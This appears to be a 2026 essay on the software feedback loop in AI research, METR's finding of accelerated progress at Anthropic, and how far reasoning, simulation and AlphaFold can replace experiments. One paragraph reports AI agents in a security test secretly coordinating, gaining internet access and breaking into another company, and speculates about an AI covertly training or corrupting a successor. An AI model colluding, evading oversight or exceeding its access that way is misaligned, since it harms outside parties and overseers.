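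Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is, but the two values can differ widely. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, give a ratio of 0.31 and an exponent of −0.65. For AI, researchers have tried to measure the ratio.

With those economy-wide values, the loop would slow down. The case for a software-driven explosion therefore assumes improvements to AI software are much easier to keep finding than improvements to technology in general. This is plausible because the efficiency of AI software has been doubling in months, while the productivity of whole economies takes decades to double.

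### The estimates of r, and what follows from them

Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the number of people publishing papers in three areas of AI research to estimate how much effort progress had taken. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide (roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only one lies entirely above 1.

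Chan and colleagues then work out how fast progress would accelerate after full automation:

1. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.
2. Each time the software doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling takes about 76% as long.
3. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
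4. At today's pace, software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, all nine take about 17 months.

After about a year and a half, AI software would improve ten times as fast as it does now, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, and replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones should speed up progress at once. Forethought guesses that this initial jump might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

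Other parts of it look generous, including the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. That is odd, because λ is supposed to allow for duplicated effort. One plausible explanation is that the number of chips grew along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress attributed to researchers really came from the chips. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is not a big change. The larger worry is that r is too high for the same reason. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, as well as the fact that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

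Most estimates of r also err in the other direction. They leave out improvements that developers make to a model after the main stage of training. They also treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies of an older one, although many mediocre researchers together may never match one genius.

The loop could still be dangerous if r were below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still becomes about thirty times better in ten months.

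### Rounds that cannot shrink to nothing

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the researchers better. But AI companies improve their models in rounds. Researchers find a better training method, then have to train a new model with it before the new model can start work. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up.

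If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the gains. An asymptote therefore requires rounds that shrink towards zero, and they have to shrink fast enough. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. But if the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Capability then becomes infinite even if every round adds only the same fixed amount.

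The table follows two AI developers that each double their system's capability in every round. The first round takes one year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, except that one developer's rounds can't be shorter than three months.

| Rounds completed | Capability | Date with no minimum | Date with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | Month 12 | Month 12 |
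| 2 | 4 times | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| 3 | 8 times | Month 21 | Month 21 |
| 4 | 16 times | Month 22.5 | Month 24 |
| 5 | 32 times | Month 23.3 | Month 27 |
| 8 | 256 times | Month 23.9 | Month 36 |
| 20 | About a million times | Just before month 24 | Month 72 |

The two developers look the same for most of two years. After that, the one with the minimum settles into steady growth of sixteenfold a year, which is still very fast.

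Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each round of improvement must take. Rewriting the program through which a model uses its tools may take seconds, but a model that did only that would soon run out of improvements. Better ways of training a model take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up as AI takes over from people, settle at a high machine-driven rate, and eventually level off. He doubts that anyone working on the subject believes in literally infinite AI. He adds that a simple tenfold speed-up, with no explosion in the mathematical sense, would still bring a decade of progress every year.

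The projection by Chan and colleagues leaves out generation time, the time it takes to produce each new model, and this matters more than the oddity about λ. By the end of the projected 17 months, the software is doubling about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If better AI researchers arrive only when a training run finishes, each model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last to keep up that pace.

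Progress would be slower if the AI workforce improved only once every three months, with their λ, β and starting speed unchanged. In a rough calculation, the roughly 500-fold improvement would take about 25 months instead of 17, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive after about three years instead of a year and a half.

### Training time and scarce chips

Developers could shorten the rounds by continuing to improve a model after its main training, which takes much less time than starting again. They could also use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. In Forethought's example, training becomes thirty times more efficient, so a company could finish the run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Training runs are long today partly by choice, and a company whose models went out of date within weeks would choose shorter ones. But Trammell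 pointed out that adding chips cannot shorten a training run indefinitely. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress.

Computing power for experiments may be the harder limit. Millions of AI researchers would produce far more ideas than a fixed stock of chips could test. Better software reduces the computing power each test needs, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model on the same chips. If ideas need testing at a size close to that of the main model, the tests have to grow too, and the number the company can run stays the same. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible in that case.

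Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from small tests. However, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big models and fairly small gains in small ones, so someone who had tested it only at a small scale might have underrated it.

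Forethought expects AI researchers to get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, choosing better tests and stopping each test as soon as the answer is clear. But when it assumes that the supply of chips stays constant, it lowers its best guess for r from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2. Progress would speed up over most of the lower range and slow down over the rest.

Training data could run short as well. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers increasingly have models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits mathematics, programming and much of AI research, but is much less suited to physical work because most of the practice data for it does not exist yet.

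### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

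The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' are. The acceleration is probably real, but "twice as fast" is only a rough estimate.

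METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most here, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

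Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

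In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers must be working perhaps ten times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Computing power did not start growing faster, so software must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Software progress also needs experiments, and if thinking and experiments matter about equally, the researchers' output must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

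If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in thinking has only doubled progress, even in the science with the quickest experiments. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights, but Anthropic's code output suggests a similar pattern. Its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, infers from this that coding agents had more than doubled the researchers' total output, but does not infer an eightfold increase. Some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling.

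Cotra and Mowshowitz both observe that a naive extrapolation of the trend leads to extremely capable AI or full automation within about a year. The extrapolation is naive because we cannot tell from one year of faster progress whether r will stay above 1 once the easy ideas are gone. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains from automation were not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though newer systems were probably getting close.

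### Tests of invention

Experiments outside the companies suggest that AI is better at engineering than at finding new ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which language models proposed ways to train other models and a computer automatically tested them. Within ten rounds of search, it found a recipe that cut the time for a small training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. This is a small version of the software feedback loop, with experiments short enough to run dozens in a day. But the models usually stopped finding better ideas early, and further search helped only occasionally. When the researchers trained a model on the results of its own experiments, the average quality of its ideas rose but its best ideas got no better, because it had settled on simple ones.

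AI agents also struggled on a broader set of 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning, published in May 2026. In each task, an agent must improve one part of a system and show that the improvement also works in other settings and at other scales. The agents were far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and they found it easier to tune existing methods than to invent new ones.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents plenty of resources and research questions from two good papers that were not yet public. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering on both questions, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard on a machine attempting their own project. Developers have also released stronger models since.

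These failures do not contradict METR's finding. Much of the progress in AI comes from small improvements and careful engineering, and a company could double its pace that way while people still supplied most of the new ideas. The failures matter more later. If small improvements run out, r would fall for a system that can only refine existing methods, and the loop would slow down until somebody invented a new one.

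### What the loop would produce

If the loop works as well as its proponents expect, after a few years the developer would have far better AI running on the same chips. That AI might be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking, where a computer can check the answers quickly, but improve much less in other subjects. Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI better than people at tasks whose results are hard to grade. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world.

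The loop is attractive to a company or a state because it needs no new factories. Forethought expects a software-driven intelligence explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among those who own the chips and the algorithms.

An AI acting on its own could do all of this research inside a data centre without a technician helping or noticing, but it would need many of somebody else's chips for months. AI systems can cooperate secretly. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Training a successor in secret would be a much larger undertaking, although an AI that already did most of a company's research might be able to corrupt the next model without extra chips.

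None of this would produce a new aircraft, virus or missile interceptor. To develop one, the improved AI would have to start with the laboratories, factories and experimental results that people already had.

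## Can better reasoning and simulation replace experiments?

Better reasoning and simulation can replace many experiments, mostly in fields where people have already done many. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the fullest case for replacing them in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even a civilisation of very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. But they expect much less waiting than most people imagine, because thought can partly replace experiment. Engineers already rely more on thought when they can't fix mistakes later. Software developers can run a program to see what breaks, but the builders of a space probe will never touch it again after launch, so they do most of their thinking beforehand.

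### Six ways to save an experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest six ways for a superhuman reasoner to save time. One is to notice that old data already contain the answer, and weather forecasting shows how much this can achieve. AI weather models learn from about forty years of records. They beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures and need far less computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the past for a day almost identical to today. Better ways of learning from the records made about forty years enough.

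Better reasoning can also help researchers find a faster test. An engineer who needs a component to last ten years can heat it, see how soon it fails and calculate how long it would last at normal temperatures. This works only if heat makes the component fail in the same way as age does, and the engineer can know that only if someone has watched similar components age.

When a good test is slow, many quick but less accurate tests run in parallel may be able to replace it. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. But the tests have to be independent. If all 25 check a drug's safety on the same type of cell in a dish, and the drug damages the liver but not those cells, the majority will wrongly show that the drug is safe, and running more of the same test won't help.

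Combining tests can save even more time, if someone can untangle the results. Say that exactly one of 1,000 samples contains a contaminant. A laboratory could test half of them, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, which takes ten rounds. Or it could number the samples in binary, which needs ten digits, and mix ten pools at once: the first from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of positive and negative pools then spells out the number of the contaminated sample. The laboratory still does ten tests, but in one round. (It would need more if several samples were contaminated.)

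An AI might also speed up experiments by using faster apparatus. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that makes a whole range of drugs from a single laboratory order, or one that responds to instructions by radio. Designing such a bacterium would probably take experiments too, and it would still have to grow. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people, because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. At that speed, a machine could do four and a half months of human thinking in the twenty minutes that a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide.

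The last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. The usual account is slightly different. In 1977 engineers launched a test satellite with a clock whose relativistic correction could be switched on later. They ran the clock uncorrected for about twenty days, found that it gained almost exactly as much time as Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched the correction on. This design let them launch before settling the question, but they still did the experiment. Hedging also gets harder quickly as the number of unknowns grows. A device with five unknowns, each with ten plausible values, would have to cope with 100,000 combinations.

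Most of these methods reduce the number of experimental rounds, and only some shorten each round. Cutting a chain of ten three-week experiments to two would reduce the total time from thirty weeks to six.

### General relativity and the Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares cite general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a case in which science did not need to wait for an experiment. Astronomers first tested the theory on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, when they measured how far the sun bent starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the theory was already clearly correct because it solved an old puzzle, which was why Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory could explain.

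Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for the eclipse test at eight years, which is right only if we count from 1911. Einstein's prediction that year came from an incomplete version of his theory and gave half the correct amount of bending. A German expedition set out to photograph the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War stopped it. Had it succeeded, it would probably have shown that his prediction was wrong. Einstein corrected the figure by reasoning when he finished the theory in November 1915, before anyone had measured the bending. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than the example they chose, though it also means that one of the best reasoners in history stood by a wrong prediction for four years.

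The history of attempts to explain Mercury's orbit is less encouraging about replacing experiments with reasoning. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing another planet, and observers found Neptune very close to where he had said. In 1859 he explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed, which became known as Vulcan, does not exist. His reasoning was about as good both times, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out that he was right only about Neptune.

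Physicists could also wait for the eclipse because nobody was building anything that depended on the answer. Fundamental physics is unusually well suited to pure thought, whereas nobody can work out the strength of a weld or the toxicity of a drug from one short equation. General relativity had no adjustable number that Einstein could tune to fit Mercury's orbit, so the match was strong evidence for the theory.

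The other historical case is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Those savings are impressive for a government project, but they amount to only 13% of the planned time and 10% of the planned budget.

The burst of speed within the project is better evidence. It came in roughly the fifteen months before the draft of June 2000, not in the final two years, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. With better machines and methods, the laboratories went from about a tenth of the sequence to more than nine tenths. This was possible because reading DNA needs hardly any experiments that must be done one after another. A laboratory can cut the genome into millions of pieces and read as many at once as its machines can handle.

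When the Human Genome Project declared its sequence complete in 2003, about 8% of the genome was still missing, much of it long stretches of repeated DNA. The machines of the time read short fragments, and a fragment of a repeat fits equally well in many places. Researchers filled most of the remaining gaps only in 2022, with machines that read far longer pieces. Better reasoning about the short fragments would not have helped much, because they didn't contain the information needed to fill the gaps.

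### What can anyone learn from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, a world full of Einsteins receives a message from the stars at one bit (a single yes or no) per second. The message consists of pictures of another universe, sent ten years apart, and people work out much of that universe's physics from the first few. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple.

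Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from data, since each extra bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit still allows a great deal to be learned from very little data. Twenty well-chosen bits could pick one theory out of a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that hardly any of those bits bear on the question. The twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty. Gravity between two apples half a metre apart would move each only about a nanometre in ten seconds, and even a faint draught would hide that. (titotal's own figure is smaller because of an arithmetic error.) The apple might be falling because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on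 everything equally. Newton's explanation looks less plausible than either because it requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

The two are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, perhaps not at the top. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Einstein started from the thought that gravity feels just like being in an accelerating spaceship. titotal's point is that the frames could not move the theory up the list. The reason is Bayes' rule, which for two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some data D gives

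P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses gave the data. If both predicted the same thing, that ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however long the reasoner thinks. A reasoner can still prefer the simpler hypothesis, which is often wise, but a preference for familiar explanations also led Le Verrier to propose Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

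titotal agrees that a real AI would be nowhere near so short of data. It could read the whole scientific literature, which must contain many answers that nobody has noticed. What matters to a would-be leader is whether the literature contains the particular measurement that separates a design that works from one that doesn't. For an alloy that nobody has ever made, it may not.

### Chaos

Some systems stay unpredictable even when the reasoner knows the right theory. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their case on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error becomes k times larger at each step, the number of steps that anyone can predict is

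n = log(largest tolerable error / initial error) / log k

*You can't predict a game of pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, calculates how quickly uncertainty about the ball's position grows. It grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so after twelve bounces an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million, to the size of the disk. Making the initial error ten times smaller would extend the prediction by only 1.4 bounces, and greater intelligence would not extend it at all.

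The usual example is the weather, which forecasters can predict at most about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit with the AI weather model GraphCast. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts to make the results match the weather that followed, which is possible only in hindsight. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and in a smaller set of forecasts some skill lasted beyond thirty days. The same starting conditions improved a different model's forecasts by at most 21%, so much of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

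Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that tiny errors grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in physics-based ones, because the training data leave out the small, fast motions in which such errors start. In one family of models, the version that moves forward a day at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The hourly version behaved more like the physics-based models and made useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. A less faithful simulation can therefore be more useful. This is acceptable for short-range weather forecasts, but AI weather models also do badly on extremes with no precedent in their records. Simulations of a new technology may have the same problem, since it may have no precedent either.

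Even so, chaos is a fairly weak argument against a technical lead. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that if chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule out human engineering too. Engineers avoid chaotic systems or tame them. A double pendulum swings unpredictably, but shaking it fast enough can hold it upright. A leader could likewise build machines that behave predictably, though it could not choose how predictable its enemies are. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for an AI to control particular people for long.

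### Calculating molecules

In principle, a computer could replace chemistry experiments by solving the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926. But electrons influence one another, so an exact solution has to account for every combination of their possible states. If each particle had only two possible states, n particles would have 2^n combinations. That is about 10^15 for 50 particles, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

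Chemists therefore use approximations. *Position* (Sargsyan and Hsu, 2026), a paper in favour of machine learning in quantum chemistry, describes one of the most accurate. Its computing time rises with the seventh power of the size of the molecule. Doubling the molecule's size makes the calculation take 128 times as long, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle a molecule less than three times as large in the same time.

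The most popular method, density functional theory, takes far less computation, but it depends on a formula that nobody knows exactly. Chemists have invented more than 400 approximations to it. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that computer searches for new molecules and materials often send laboratories too many candidates, a large share of which fail. They trained their own approximation, Skala, on about 400,000 highly accurate calculations, so it needed few new experiments. Its average error on a standard set of problems is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, while the usual target for predicting experiments is about 1. An error of 2.8 in a reaction's energy barrier would make its predicted speed at room temperature wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

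Better reasoning can sometimes get around the exponential growth in computation. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026), Zhai, Li and colleagues studied the cluster of metal atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Many researchers had thought that simulating even a standard simplified model of it would require a quantum computer. Zhai and colleagues realised that the problem was mostly to rank many fairly simple states, and they estimated the model's energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole on ordinary computers. An AI research system might find many more shortcuts like this. But they call this energy "only the starting point" for understanding how the cluster makes ammonia.

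### AlphaFold

The best example of prediction replacing laboratory work is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding one protein's shape by experiment often took a year or more, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads the company's science programme, puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars and reports that the company's database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

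AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined and placed in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) put the number at around 170,000, but it was probably lower. Sargsyan and Hsu note that DeepMind used only structures released by 30 April 2018, when the archive held roughly 140,000. Many of these were structures of the same proteins, since a later count in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* found just over 180,000 structures for about 55,000 distinct proteins.

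AlphaFold can spare biologists many experiments because it draws on the results of so many earlier ones. Even at $100,000 each, the 140,000 protein structures in the archive would have cost $14 billion, and few other fields have a comparable archive. It also helped that many proteins share similar folds. Sargsyan and Hsu cite an analysis that credits AlphaFold's success to recognising familiar folds, nearly all of which were already in the archive.

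AlphaFold's predictions are good but not perfect. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared them with X-ray experiments. For the positions that AlphaFold predicted with the highest confidence, the typical error was 0.6 ångströms. That is less than half the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms, but twice the typical difference between two experiments on the same protein. About 10% of these positions were wrong by more than 2 ångströms, and only 36% of the positions in human proteins reached that level of confidence. The version tested did not account for drugs and other small molecules that attach to a protein, though AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does predict such attachments.

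Researchers still have to test the fine details of a protein's shape, how the protein moves and what it does in a living cell. A drug that fits the predicted shape may never reach its target, or may stick to other proteins. If finding the shape takes one year of a ten-year drug project, predicting it instantly would still leave nine years of work. AlphaFold does speed up some of the remaining laboratory work. *AlphaFold two years on* describes how crystallographers use the predicted shapes as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data, including cases where every earlier starting point had failed.

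### Which fields can do without experiments?

Simulation works best where people know the rules that govern a system, have enough computing power to calculate their consequences, and have plenty of past results to check against. Fields differ greatly in all three.

| Field | How far can computing replace experiments? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Entirely | A proof needs no measurements, and a program can check every step |
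| Software and hacking | Almost entirely | The tester can run the real program, though a target's private systems may differ from the copy |
| Aircraft and engines | Mostly, for designs close to existing ones | The equations are reliable, but turbulence, wear and manufacturing faults still cause surprises |
| Protein shapes | Mostly, for single proteins | Decades of experiments provided the training data |
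| Chemistry and materials | Enough to shorten the list of candidates | Exact calculations cost too much, and a stable material may be hard to make |
| Cell biology | A little | Thousands of parts interact, and nobody has measured most of the interactions |
| Clinical medicine | Hardly at all | Patients differ, and some side effects take years to appear |

In materials science, even a shortened list of candidates can be long. Kohli describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Someone still has to make the promising ones and test their properties.

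The answer can also differ between projects in the same field. After 1992 the United States kept its nuclear warheads in service for decades without exploding one, partly by simulating them on supercomputers. Its scientists could check those simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. A country designing its first warhead could buy similar computers, but it would have no test data of its own to check its simulations against.

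## How much is AI speeding up laboratory work today?

AI is speeding up the desk work of science noticeably and the laboratory work much less. Mathematics, which is nearly all desk work, moved fastest in 2026. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) lists some of OpenAI's results. The company's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane, and the company announced that as many as 10,000 agents had together proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. In October it released 722 manuscripts by a model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

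A less famous problem gives a better idea of the pace. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks in which no point has more than a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps of each other. The table's log lists 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, spread over 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that the older history is incomplete and that the timing alone does not prove AI caused the burst.

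Mathematics can move this quickly because testing an idea takes almost no time or money. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, then use the result immediately in the next attempt. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

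AI has sped up drug discovery and experimental biology far less than mathematics, as Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Mathematicians also have a backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) quotes Thang Luong, who led one of the company's mathematics projects, on the coming "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can review them. But an AI can build on a checked theorem before anyone understands it, while chemists have to make a compound before they can use it in further work.

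### What scientists report

The most direct numbers come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The study analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, catalogued more than 2,600 specialised scientific AI models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. On average they report saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a forty-hour week, that would let them do about a fifth more work. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

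Checking AI output uses up some of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, a scientist who loses a quarter of them gets about 15% more work done instead of 20%. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), scientists in health and the life sciences spend the largest share of their saved time on checking. In those fields, checking a prediction often requires doing the experiment.

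The survey's participants came from online panels, which could have attracted frequent AI users. If so, the survey probably overstates how much time scientists in general save, and perhaps how far their bottlenecks have moved. A sample of heavy users might be more useful, though, for judging a future in which everyone uses AI heavily. The time savings are also participants' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

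Laboratory work does not yet limit the pace of research everywhere. Gamble reports that nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. The share rose to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering, but even there most respondents named something else.

Records of what scientists ask AI to do help explain why the gains are still modest. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions. Its main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. Both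 studies cover people using AI as an assistant. An AI research system that ran whole projects might do better, but it would still have to wait for laboratory work.

### What are extra ideas worth?

A longer list of hypotheses helps a laboratory only if someone can tell which ones are good. Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and that the laboratory has time to test one. The expected quality of the idea it picks is then

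expected quality = ρ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the expected quality of the best of N ideas, measured in standard deviations above the average, and ρ is the correlation between the laboratory's ranking of the ideas and their true quality. The value of m(N) is 1.54 for ten ideas and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Ideas to choose from | Weak ranking (ρ = 0.3) | Strong ranking (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.39 |
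| 10,000 | 1.16 | 3.47 |

When hypotheses are ranked poorly, generating a thousand times as many helps less than ranking the original ten better. Codreanu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, so we can't tell how useful their growing backlog is. DeBardeleben cites research in which automatic ranking of hypotheses remained far from reliable.

In some fields, though, AI is already good at choosing what to test. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude was given 15 targets and designed proteins that attached to 14 of them, an early step in developing many drugs. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. At those rates, a laboratory would need about three to five tests for each success instead of seven to ten, although the comparison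 is with typical projects, not with experts working on the same targets.

Google DeepMind describes a small comparison in which Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's helped, but five drugs are too few to show reliably which of them picks better.

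Co-Scientist also took two days to produce a hypothesis about how antibiotic resistance spreads, which a team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out. The company says that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years, which is plausible. But the team spent part of that decade proving the hypothesis, while Co-Scientist only ranked it first of five.

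DeBardeleben considers the objection that testing won't become the bottleneck because choosing and checking also involve reasoning, so better AI should speed them up too. He accepts this except where the answer depends on a measurement that nobody has made. In those cases, speeding up the work requires the laboratory to make measurements faster.

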